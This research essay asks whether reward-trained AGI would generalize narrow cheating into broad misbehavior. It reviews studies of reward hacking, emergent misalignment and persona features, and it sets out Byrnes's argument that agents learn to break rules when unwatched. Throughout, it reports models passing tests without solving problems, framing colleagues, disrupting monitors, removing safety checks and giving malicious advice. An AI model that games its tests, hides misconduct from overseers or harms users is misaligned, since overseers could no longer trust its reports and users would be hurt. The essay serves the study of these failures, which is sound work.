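# Would a brain-like AGI trained by reward generalize narrow misbehavior into broad misbehavior?

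## The question and four ways a rewarded misdeed can spread

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior in a language model after training on one narrow kind of misbehavior. Researchers reported in February 2025 that chatbots trained to write unsafe computer code went on to recommend crimes and to claim that machines should enslave people. Those chatbots had learned most of what they knew from human text. It is an open question whether the same would happen in an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learned its values from reward, roughly as animals and people do. Nobody has built such a machine, and the answer would depend on what earned it reward and what it encountered in training.

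Suppose trainers give a software-writing agent a task and some automatic tests, and reward it whenever the tests pass. The agent discovers that it can pass without solving the task, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting reward in a way the designers did not intend. After many such rewards, the agent routinely cheats on coding tests. Will it also lie to its users, harm people, or sabotage its colleagues, even though nobody rewarded it for doing those things?

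### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have such broad effects comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the journal version of work they first released in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a small extra set of examples. The set held 6,000 coding requests that didn't mention security, each answered with code that had a security hole, without a comment or warning. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the machine full rights over the copy.

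After this, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back from training, as intended. Surprisingly, it also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, had GPT-4o score each answer for harmfulness, and discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning answers plainly at odds with human values, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some of the answers that Betley and colleagues print, the model suggests that a bored user go through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs and that a user who has had enough of her husband hire a hitman. The rate rose to about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

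Their control conditions matter more here than the headline rate. Models fine-tuned in the same way on secure code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself cause the effect. The same insecure code also did no comparable damage when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for a security class. Because only the reason for giving the code differed, Betley and colleagues hypothesize, but have not established, that the effect depends on the assistant's "perceived intent", so that giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user generalizes differently from supplying it on request.

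They also compared the insecure-code models with "jailbroken" models, which were trained on other examples to stop refusing harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, but gave harmful responses to people who hadn't asked for them.

The researchers call the resulting behavior diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and they don't settle what causes it. They also concede that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice, since giving an alarming answer to a question about ruling the world is different from acting on it. The effect does go somewhat beyond such answers, because they also found more deception and worse scores on a benchmark of ethical choices in text games.

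This kind of fine-tuning doesn't use reward. It takes a model already trained to predict human writing and adjusts it until it reproduces the example answers. The agent in the coding case instead learns from the rewards its own actions bring. That difference might be unimportant or decisive, and to see why, we need to understand how such an agent works.

### What a brain-like AGI would be

The most detailed picture comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AI that can do things like invent technologies and run complex projects, using algorithms similar to those the human brain uses for the same purposes. He believes it would be a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and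 error. "Model-based" means that the system plans using a model of the world, and "actor-critic" means that one part proposes actions and another judges them.

The coding agent's world model holds what the agent has learned about how things work, including what happens to a test when someone edits the file that contains it. Its planner comes up with a thought, such as "I will make the program print the expected answers", and its value function estimates how good that plan is. If the estimate is high, the agent keeps the plan in mind and acts on it. Otherwise, it moves on to the next idea. All three parts learn, but the reward function is fixed. It issues reward, in this case when the tests pass. In people, on Byrnes's account, the corresponding part consists of innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In a brain-like AGI, he writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI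 Safety”* (2026), the reward function would be an empty slot in the source code that the programmers could fill with whatever they liked.

The value function learns from reward prediction errors. The error is the reward received minus the reward predicted, plus, when events unfold over time, the change in expected future reward. The estimated value of cheating rises if cheating brings more reward than expected, falls if it brings less, and stops changing once the prediction is right. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels this error, which is a large part of why the comparison with brains is plausible at all.

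*The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's introduction to brain-like-AGI safety, points out that many different value functions fit the same history of rewards but assign different values to new situations. For example, punishing an agent for lying and punishing it for getting caught lying can produce identical records. Likewise, the coding agent's thousand rewarded cheats are consistent with valuing that particular trick, valuing the deception of anyone who checks its work, or caring less about rules in general. For a system with a value function, asking how narrow misbehavior generalizes means asking which of these it learns.

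Researchers disagree about whether AGI will look anything like this. A largely sympathetic Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work says his theory of the brain is far from validated in its details. It also reports that many AI researchers expect sufficiently large language models to reach AGI without continual learning or an explicit world model. If that happens, according to the essay, the theory has little to offer AI safety. The neuroscience is disputed too. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns from scratch, a view he says most evolutionary psychologists would reject.

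Byrnes expects AGI to take this form because he thinks that language models get almost all their abilities from imitating people, and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people have already written. He made this case most recently in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). Some commenters on that essay were not persuaded. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, and thought that this, perhaps with some change to memory, could be enough for open-ended invention. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could take less time or more.

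The dispute has limited bearing on the question. Byrnes argues that language models and reinforcement-learning agents are such different algorithms that "You can't extrapolate from one to the other." If he is right, the insecure-code experiment is no evidence that a brain-like AGI would develop broad misbehavior in the same way, nor is the good behavior of most chatbots evidence that it would behave well. But he also thinks his worries about reward would apply to future language models whose competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. So there may be a range of systems in between, to which conclusions about pure reinforcement-learning agents would apply to some degree.

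### Four kinds of spillover

Spillover is any increase in unrewarded misbehavior outside the situation in which misbehavior earned reward. The increase is measured against an agent that had the same coding tasks but was rewarded only for honest solutions. That agent might also lie to a user now and then, so only lies in excess of its lies count. Misbehavior that was itself rewarded doesn't count. If false progress reports had also brought the coding agent reward, because users rated them highly, it would have learned each trick from its own reward, and nothing would have spread from one to the other.

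Value spread is spillover that happens because other acts share features with the rewarded one and so gain value. On Byrnes's description, the value function evaluates a new thought by matching parts of it to old thoughts whose outcomes it has learned. Printing the expected answers has several features that other acts can share: it fools a checker, skips tedious work, and claims a success that never happened. Falsely telling a user that a bug is gone has most of these features, so it gains some value too. Physically hurting the user has none of them. We would therefore expect the coding agent to fake other test results often, file some false progress reports, lie even less often about subjects far from its work, and be no more violent than before.

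The second kind is weakened aversion, in which reward wears down a learned dislike of harm or rule-breaking. Suppose earlier training punished the agent for many sorts of violation, so that it gave a low estimate to any plan it recognized as against the rules. Each rewarded cheat then brings more reward than predicted, which gradually raises its estimate for rule-breaking. If the dislike was general, it weakens for other violations too. The agent will shade the truth when the truth is awkward and help with a harmful request it would once have refused, but it has not acquired a taste for harm, so it will not go looking for a colleague to sabotage. This kind of spillover should not occur in an agent that never had the dislike.

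In learned opportunism, the case that worries Byrnes, the agent learns that it benefits from breaking rules when it isn't caught. He argues that no overseer catches every violation, so training reinforces "follow rules" inconsistently and "follow rules unless we can get away with it" consistently, and the agent's motivation eventually settles on the latter. (His argument concerns what he calls behaviorist reward, which depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world.) Such a coding agent behaves excellently unless it can gain from misbehaving undetected. It lies about the bug if the user can't check, and it sabotages only those colleagues whose review would expose the cheating. It might harm people if the stakes were high enough and nobody would find out.

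The last way is character change, in which the system comes to act as a bad sort of agent even when it gains nothing by doing so. This idea fits language models best. In a plain-language account of its research on emergent misalignment, OpenAI describes models as acting like different "personas", some honest and some careless or misleading, depending on the content they have learned from. The coding agent with a changed character deletes a colleague's files for no benefit and gives a stranger dangerous medical advice. It is less clear what a character would consist of in a brain-like AGI, which would have no personas learned from predicting text. But it might have a self-image, and plans might score well just because they fit that image.

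It is also possible that the misbehavior spreads very little. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov ran an experiment close to the coding case with two language models and found more cheating on some unfamiliar tasks but essentially no broad misalignment. They think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward or a bad character.

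### Which observations tell them apart

All four kinds can produce the same lie to the same user. They come apart when an experimenter varies the circumstances of the lie.

| Kind of spillover | What sets the misbehavior off | Harm that gains nothing | Watched against unwatched | As situations resemble the coding tests less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value spread | A resemblance to the rewarded cheat | Only in situations close to the cheat | Little difference, unless watching changed the reward in training | Rates fall steadily |
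| Weakened aversion | A request or temptation that the agent used to resist | No | No new difference | Rates hold up as far as the old dislike reached |
| Learned opportunism | A gain and a low risk of detection | No | Large difference | Rates follow gain and risk |
| Character change | Nothing in particular | Yes, even far from the cheat | Little difference, unless the character is a sly one | Rates fall little |

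Harm that gains the agent nothing is strong evidence of character change if it is also unlike anything that earned reward. The second condition matters because a value function stores its estimates. An agent rewarded for fooling checkers may keep fooling them for a while on tasks that carry no reward, because it still assigns the act a high value. An observer would see pointless deceit, though the agent's character need not have changed. Advice to hire a hitman, from a model whose only training in misbehavior was writing insecure code, meets both conditions, so the insecure-code result looks more like character change than like any of the other three ways a misdeed can spread.

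Comparing behavior in watched and unwatched conditions identifies the opportunist. Byrnes gives an example of why punishment would not remove the tendency. A man in prison tries to escape a few times, and each time he is caught and severely punished. Later there is a riot, the guards are dead, the front gate is open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners abroad. We would expect him to leave. He learned from the punishments which escapes fail, but he still wants to get out. By the same reasoning, a coding agent's good behavior under observation is very little evidence of what it would do unobserved.

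The comparison also has a weakness, because it may not distinguish a learned cue from a calculation about getting caught. Betley and colleagues also produced models that gave misaligned answers only when a certain trigger, such as a particular word, appeared in the user's message. Those models had learned to respond to a cue, which need not involve weighing anything. If the coding agent had only ever cheated when a certain monitoring message was absent, it might likewise have tied cheating to the missing message, and an experimenter who switched the message on and off would mistake that habit for a calculation. A better test uses signs of observation that the agent can understand but has never met in training, and varies the odds of detection gradually. An opportunist should misbehave less as detection becomes more likely. The agent must also believe that the unwatched condition is unwatched,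 which gets harder to arrange as agents get smarter.

If misbehavior becomes less common as situations become less like those in training, that suggests value spread but doesn't prove it, because other kinds of learning evidently produce the same pattern. Betley and colleagues found it in GPT-4o after fine-tuning that involved no reward and no value function. In one variant of their experiment, they fine-tuned the model only on number sequences. Another copy of the model had written these under instructions to be "evil and misaligned", and they contained many numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The researchers removed the instructions from the training data. The resulting model still gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. The insecure-code models also became more misaligned when they had to answer in the form of code.

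How far value spreads depends on which acts the agent's world model treats as similar, and a programmer may group them differently. To a programmer, printing the expected answers and lying about a bug may seem similar, and forging a medical record entirely different. If the agent's world model classes all three as "cheating", value would spread to all of them, and the predicted slope would be nearly flat over a wide range of misdeeds. Value spread then starts to look like character change, and only cruelty or damage that involves no cheating would still distinguish the two.

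Weakened aversion is a loss of reluctance to misbehave, without any new goal. The jailbroken models are the obvious parallel, since they did harmful things when a user wanted them to and otherwise behaved much as before. The insecure-code models don't fit, because they kept most of their refusals and misbehaved unprompted. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a related view, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. But erosion may not be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had never had safety training. They caution against reading too much into its exact rates, because the model answered everything in code and it was hard to tell an insecure program from a hostile one.

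### A spy and a child

A spy can spend years lying for work, praised by her employer and kept alive by the lies, and still be truthful at home. This is not spillover by the definition above, so a long history of rewarded deception need not lead to deception elsewhere. A value function could learn a similar distinction. Byrnes notes that the value function of MuZero, a game-playing program, could learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, and "lying is good on assignment" is not obviously a harder exception to learn.

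But her honesty at home is ambiguous, since she may be truthful there only because lying at home has never benefited her. The test is a situation where a lie would benefit her and her husband could never uncover it, perhaps one about a gambling debt. If she lies then, and wouldn't have before she took the job, the training has spread as opportunism, which ordinary evenings at home would never have revealed.

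The spy doesn't seem to have been rewarded for a misdeed, since her own side told her to lie. This matches the control in which users asked for the insecure code. Anthropic found much the same in a model trained by reward. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the broader misalignment went away when the training framed the hack as acceptable, even though the model still learned to hack. But permission might not protect a brain-like AGI, because it can only affect a value function if the agent's world model represents it and if it has mattered to reward before. An agent that has never had reason to distinguish permitted deception from unpermitted deception may value both.

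The child's case is harder to classify. A boy at nursery hits a playmate several times, and each time the playmate drops a toy truck and the boy gets it. Then he hits his little sister at home. The first time he hits her is probably spillover. If she drops her toy too, the second time no longer counts as spillover, because hitting her has now been rewarded directly.

All four kinds of spread could explain the first time he hit his sister. The value of hitting may have spread to her because she resembles the playmate and was holding a toy. Nursery may have weakened his learned aversion to hitting, so he hit her when she annoyed him. He may have hit her out of opportunism, having worked out that hitting gets results when no adult is in the room. Or his character may have changed, so that he now sees himself as a boy who hits. A parent could partly distinguish these explanations by watching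 him in different situations. If he hits her when she has no toy and has done nothing to him, weakened aversion and opportunism look unlikely, but value spread is still possible because hitting itself may have gained value. To distinguish value spread from a change of character, the parent would have to check whether he has also started to tell lies and break things that nobody is playing with. If he waits until the parent has left, that favors opportunism, unless the nursery teacher was always out of the room too, in which case the absence of an adult may simply be part of the situation in which he learned to hit.

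He may also be doing several of these things at once. A boy who has stopped minding that he hurts people can more easily notice when hurting them benefits him. Similarly, the coding agent's aversion might weaken first and make opportunism easier, and a test at the end of training would detect only the opportunism.

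## What rewarding narrow misbehavior does to language models

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is the closest existing match to the coding agent's training, although the models studied had all already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Researchers have rewarded two kinds of misbehavior this way, bad advice and cheating on programming tests, and the results differ considerably.

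### Rewarding bad answers

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, for being wrong. They trained separate copies in computer code, health advice, legal advice and car maintenance. Each run used 6,000 synthetic prompts, and a second OpenAI model graded the answers and was told to reward inaccurate advice or vulnerable code. In a matching set of runs, the grader rewarded accurate advice and secure code instead. The researchers then asked each copy 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, a stricter standard than the original experiment used.

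Before this training, o3-mini scored 0% for misalignment, and the copies rewarded for good answers stayed there. Most of the others became more misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues report each run at the last point where no more than about 5% of its answers were incoherent. Their chart of these misalignment rates has a scale that runs to 30%, compared with 80% for GPT-4o models fine-tuned on written examples of bad advice, though the starting model was also different. The ordinary o3-mini never learned to earn much reward for bad health advice, and its misalignment stayed at zero.

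In the fine-tuning experiments, a model instructed to be wrong wrote the example answers, which might have carried traces of its misalignment into the new model. The reinforcement learning result makes this explanation of emergent misalignment less likely, because a grader's score is a single number that carries far less information, yet it was enough to produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because training draws on something the model already represents. If so, the spread of misbehavior depends heavily on what the model represented before the first reward.

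The researchers also repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" o3-mini, trained similarly but without the safety data. It still refused some requests, and it too scored 0% at the start. But when rewarded for bad answers, it became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Fine-tuning on written examples had shown no such difference between a safety-trained and a helpful-only GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the starting model's behavior matters more when a model trains on its own outputs. This makes sense because a grader can only reward what the model tries. If the model almost never writes anything malicious, there is little malice to reward, whereas written examples supply the bad behavior whatever the model's habits are.

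They didn't test the conjecture directly, and the two comparisons used different models. Safety training may not always help, either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports in its full title that the direction of the effect "Depends on Environment Design". But if the conjecture is right, it matters for a brain-like AGI, which would learn its values from its own behavior from the beginning. What it happened to try early on would strongly influence what later rewards could reinforce.

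### Rewarding models for passing tests without solving the problem

The same study includes an experiment much closer to the coding agent. A model in the o3-mini family trained on programming tasks with a weak grader, which didn't detect when the model passed the tests without solving the problem. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A second copy, trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, almost never tried to cheat.

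Both copies scored 0% on the 44 questions, so rewarding heavy cheating over a whole training run produced none of the malice that rewarding bad advice had produced in a closely related model. But it did have narrower effects. Wang and colleagues asked both copies questions that required tools they didn't have, and checked whether they confidently answered anyway. They also set up scenarios in which the model could remove a safety check that was getting in the way of its objective, such as making a piece of software more efficient. Both kinds of misbehavior became more common in the cheating copy during training and less common in the other. The cheating copy did no worse on a third test, which asked about events too recent for the model to know about.

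The two experiments differ in who is harmed. Bad health advice hurts the person who asked for it, while passing a flawed test mostly wastes the trainers' time. The experiments also differ in other ways, including their tasks and graders, so the comparison suggests an explanation but doesn't establish it.

Anthropic found a much stronger effect in models that learned to reward hack in its production coding environments: they became misaligned on unrelated tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported this in November 2025, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute. The UK researchers could not tell whether the finding held outside Anthropic, because they had no access to Claude's weights or the details of its training, so they tried to reproduce it with open models.

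### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose entire training process is public, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. They trained all four models on competitive programming problems hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The tests had three flaws, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem.

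A model will rarely find such flaws without help, so the researchers told it about them in two ways. In the prompted setting, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them, so a model that hacked was disobeying as well as cheating. In the other setting, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and blog posts, that described the hacks. It then had a short course of instruction-following training, followed by reinforcement learning with no hints. The researchers also combined the two settings through a configuration error.

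They also ran the same reinforcement learning with the flaws fixed, so that only real solutions earned reward. The definition of spillover requires almost exactly this comparison.

Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment with four of Anthropic's six tests: Betley and colleagues' free-form questions, a set of "alignment questions", a test of whether the model disrupts a monitor, and a test of whether it frames a colleague. They dropped the other two as unsuitable for open models. Their judge counted only clear cases, such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm, because the original judges had often scored a small model's confusion as malice. The table gives the results, in percent, for the runs they list. For the prompted setting, they list only the runs with the most egregious misalignment.

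| Source of knowledge | Model | Aggregate | Frames colleague | Disrupts monitor | Alignment questions | Free-form questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B (no hacking) | 4.0 | 18 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.3 | 18 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 4 | 18 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 27 | 7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
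| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, first run | 10.1 | 44 | 2 | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, second run | 14.8 | 71 | 3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3 | 0 | 14 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | Olmo 32B | 5.6 | 16 | 3 | 11.5 | 3.2 |

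The aggregates are not very informative. Each is the sum of the four rates divided by six, the number of tests in Anthropic's set, so a plain average of the four would be 50% higher. More importantly, they combine very different results. After training on the synthetic documents, one Olmo 7B model framed the colleague 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the free-form questions, compared with 20% for the insecure-code GPT-4o. A second run that differed only in its random seed framed the colleague 39% of the time.

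It is also unclear how much of this comes from the hacking. The run in the first row of the table never learned to hack, as the researchers confirmed when a reader asked, but it framed the colleague as often as the prompted Olmo 7B that did learn. After synthetic documents, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its no-hack baseline. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, despite its higher rates, because its baseline had also drifted a little toward misalignment. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone. In the combined setting, all four models learned to hack, and three became significantly more misaligned, but GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

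These rates may look low partly because the models are not very prone to emergent misalignment, however they are trained. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, its aggregate rose by only about 4 points.

### Two complications

The synthetic documents raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not reported. So a model can apparently become somewhat more misaligned by reading about reward hacking, without being rewarded for it. Reading can't explain all of the misalignment, since the documents made no significant difference to Olmo 7B, which ended up with the highest rates. But a brain-like AGI that learned to cheat without reading about cheating would avoid this part of the effect. In a smaller replication from June 2026, the *research note on negated reward hacking*, documents alone also increased misalignment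 in some runs of a Qwen model, but there was no clear connection between hacking and broader misbehavior. The model used a simpler cheat instead of the hacks described in the documents. With only a few runs per condition, these results are suggestive at most.

The other complication is that a model can hack without saying so in its reasoning. Trainers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behavior. Olmo models trained with this penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem. Models trained without it mentioned the hack more often and showed more misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that hacks without mentioning it may have memorized the trick, which would make the hacking less likely to affect its other behavior.

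If that is right, it would matter whether an agent thinks of what it is doing as cheating when the reward arrives. However, the evidence is thin. The penalty might reduce misalignment just by keeping the model near a well-behaved starting point, whatever the model thinks about. The researchers compared only a few runs and don't claim to have shown the cause. A reader who deleted the reasoning from one of their models found that the model still hacked in 20 out of 20 samples, so at least in that model the written reasoning didn't produce the cheating.

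The replication also weakens Anthropic's finding that describing the hack as acceptable removes the broader misalignment. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on Olmo 7B, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. Contrary to Anthropic's result, models whose instructions permitted or encouraged the hack did the most framing and monitor disruption. The researchers agree with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this.

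### Models that find the hacks themselves

Yudelson and Ivanov removed the hints altogether. Their models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, received neither documents nor prompts about the hacks and discovered them through trial and error in a varied set of coding tasks. This comes closer to the coding agent than any of the other experiments, and the lack of broad misalignment extended to Anthropic's tests, where both models scored around zero. (Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, but it had done that before training too.)

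Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since fine-tuning them on written examples, as in the insecure-code experiment, produced it. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it cheated, which counts against the idea that describing its own conduct as cheating is enough to make a model's misbehavior spread. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke this spread by telling the models during training that hacking was terrible and evil. The hacking dipped, then recovered, and the models' behavior on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

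They consider several possible reasons why they found a much weaker effect than Anthropic, including that their training was too short or too poorly tuned, and that almost all of their tasks involved software. Another possibility is that synthetic documents teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, which it may associate with malice, so that rewarding one hack strengthens the whole trait. This would fit the order of the results, with a strong effect in Anthropic's experiment, a weaker one in the replication and almost none here. But prompted models, which had seen no synthetic documents, also became misaligned in Anthropic's experiment and, to some extent, in the replication. A prompt might have the same effect as the documents, though, by describing the hacks as a group.

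The effect may also be rarer than published results suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several groups had tried to induce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks, failed, and published nothing. Outsiders can't check this claim, but null results often go unpublished.

### Which kinds of spillover appear

The best evidence of character change comes from o3-mini after it was rewarded for bad answers. A malicious reply to a question about ruling the world gains the model nothing and doesn't much resemble vulnerable code. In some chains of thought, the rewarded models also referred to themselves as someone other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona". The evidence is less clear for the models that gave bad advice, because over a fifth of the 44 questions concern health and many of the rest ask for advice. When a model rewarded for bad health advice gives a dangerous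 answer about a hangover, it is close to repeating the rewarded act. Value spread could explain some of these answers.

Cheating on tests mostly led to similar behavior, as value spread predicts. A model that confidently answers a question without the necessary tool is also claiming a success that never happened. Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked far more often in software tasks than elsewhere, although their hacking also rose somewhat on tasks unrelated to software. In the replication, models also framed colleagues, which is harder to classify. This doesn't look much like passing a test, but its rate varied widely between models and between runs, and a broadly bad character should also have shown up in the free-form answers.

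There is little evidence that reward causes broad misbehavior mainly by weakening the model's aversion to it. If it did, the helpful-only o3-mini should have changed less than the ordinary one, because it had less safety training to weaken, but it changed more. This isn't decisive, since the helpful-only model still had some refusals, which reward may have removed more easily.

Learned opportunism has some support, mostly from tests of whether a model's behavior tracks what gets rewarded. The cheating o3-mini removed safety checks that were obstacles to its objective. Golechha and colleagues also found that telling a misaligned Olmo 32B that it was under evaluation reduced its misbehavior more than telling it to act ethically. The same notice slightly increased misbehavior in a model that hadn't learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues aren't confident in the effect, because the differences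 were small and they tested only two models.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, provide the strongest evidence. To measure how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes graders reward, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of Python code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If a model ignores graders, each copy should use the style its graders reward no more often than the other copy does. The gap between the copies was 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 in a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, apparently Yudelson and Ivanov's. Training Kimi to reward hack changed the gap much less.

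This seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's view that their models never acquired a general drive for reward. The two findings are compatible if GPT-OSS learned to do what it knows will be rewarded, but not to search for what will be rewarded when it doesn't know. In unfamiliar tasks it often tried the first exploit it thought of and then gave up, and it did best where the scoring was obvious. A more capable agent of this kind might search harder.

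Højmark and colleagues studied something closer to misbehavior than a choice of coding style. They tested snapshots from a training run of o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although the task was impossible without it. Late in training, the model's honesty depended far more on its beliefs about graders than it had early on. But the run was ordinary capabilities training, and the researchers had no matching run in which cheating was never rewarded, so the change may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarded misbehavior.

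## Whether the spread depends on imitating human text

Every model in these experiments learned to predict text, most of it written by people, before anyone trained it to misbehave. The experiments are weak evidence about a brain-like AGI if the broad misbehavior depends on what the models absorbed from that text, but much stronger evidence if it comes from the way neural networks generalize.

Researchers haven't settled whether the spread depends on imitating human text. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the competing explanations rest on different combinations of data, models and training setups, so nobody can yet test them against each other. One explanation is that training selects a bad character the model could already play. Another is that a general lesson is easier to learn than a narrow one. A third is damage, either to the model's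 safety training or to its ability to keep characters apart. More than one could be true, but they have different implications for an agent that has never imitated anyone.

### Selecting a character

To continue a story well, a language model has to represent what the people in it want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic give the example of a woman who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. A model that couldn't represent his dilemma would struggle to predict what he does next. By learning to predict enough such passages, a model becomes able to simulate many real people, fictional characters and AIs. According to the persona selection model, which the researchers don't claim to have invented, later training mostly refines one of these characters, called the Assistant, and this is the character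 chatbot users talk to.

This gives a simple rule for predicting what a model will learn from a training example. The Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Someone who gives an unsuspecting user insecure code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the Assistant becomes more malicious in general. If the user asked for insecure code, the same answer is only evidence that the Assistant follows instructions. The rule therefore predicts the difference between the insecure-code models and the controls in which users had asked for the code. It also fits a result in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, since a person from the 19th century might do both.

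The most direct evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed part of its pretraining data, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then selected 1,000 features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and turned these up or down to see whether the model's behavior changed. Ten had strong effects. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

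Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies such a character because the character makes the wrong answers in the training data more likely. The character's other behavior then appears too. The toxic persona feature also became more active in a model that had learned to reward hack, even though the model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. So rewarding cheating may slightly strengthen a bad character without any visible result, although a more active feature is not itself misbehavior.

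*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis of four open models. Turning up individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This looks like good evidence that the bad characters come from human writing, although fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned. Fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses based on the same content did. Perhaps a model becomes misaligned only when the examples show the Assistant itself behaving like a villain. The persona selection model would predict this, since a story about someone else is little evidence about the Assistant.

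How far a trained behavior spreads also seems to depend on the role the model is playing when it learns it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models to misbehave while playing a particular role, such as "Competitor", and the misbehavior stayed partly confined to that role. But when the researchers first trained the model to respond in that role much as it did by default, reward hacking spread almost completely, and the paper's measure of narrowness fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

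It is less certain that the characters come from human text. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers from a speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and the differences in its internal activity defined a small "persona subspace". Blocking this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. Pushing the original model along the persona subspace made it give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So the structure that carried the misbehavior existed before the harmful training. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the intervention may have prevented the learning as a whole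 and not specifically the spread of misbehavior. The model had also already been through chatbot training, so the subspace may have come from that stage rather than from human text.

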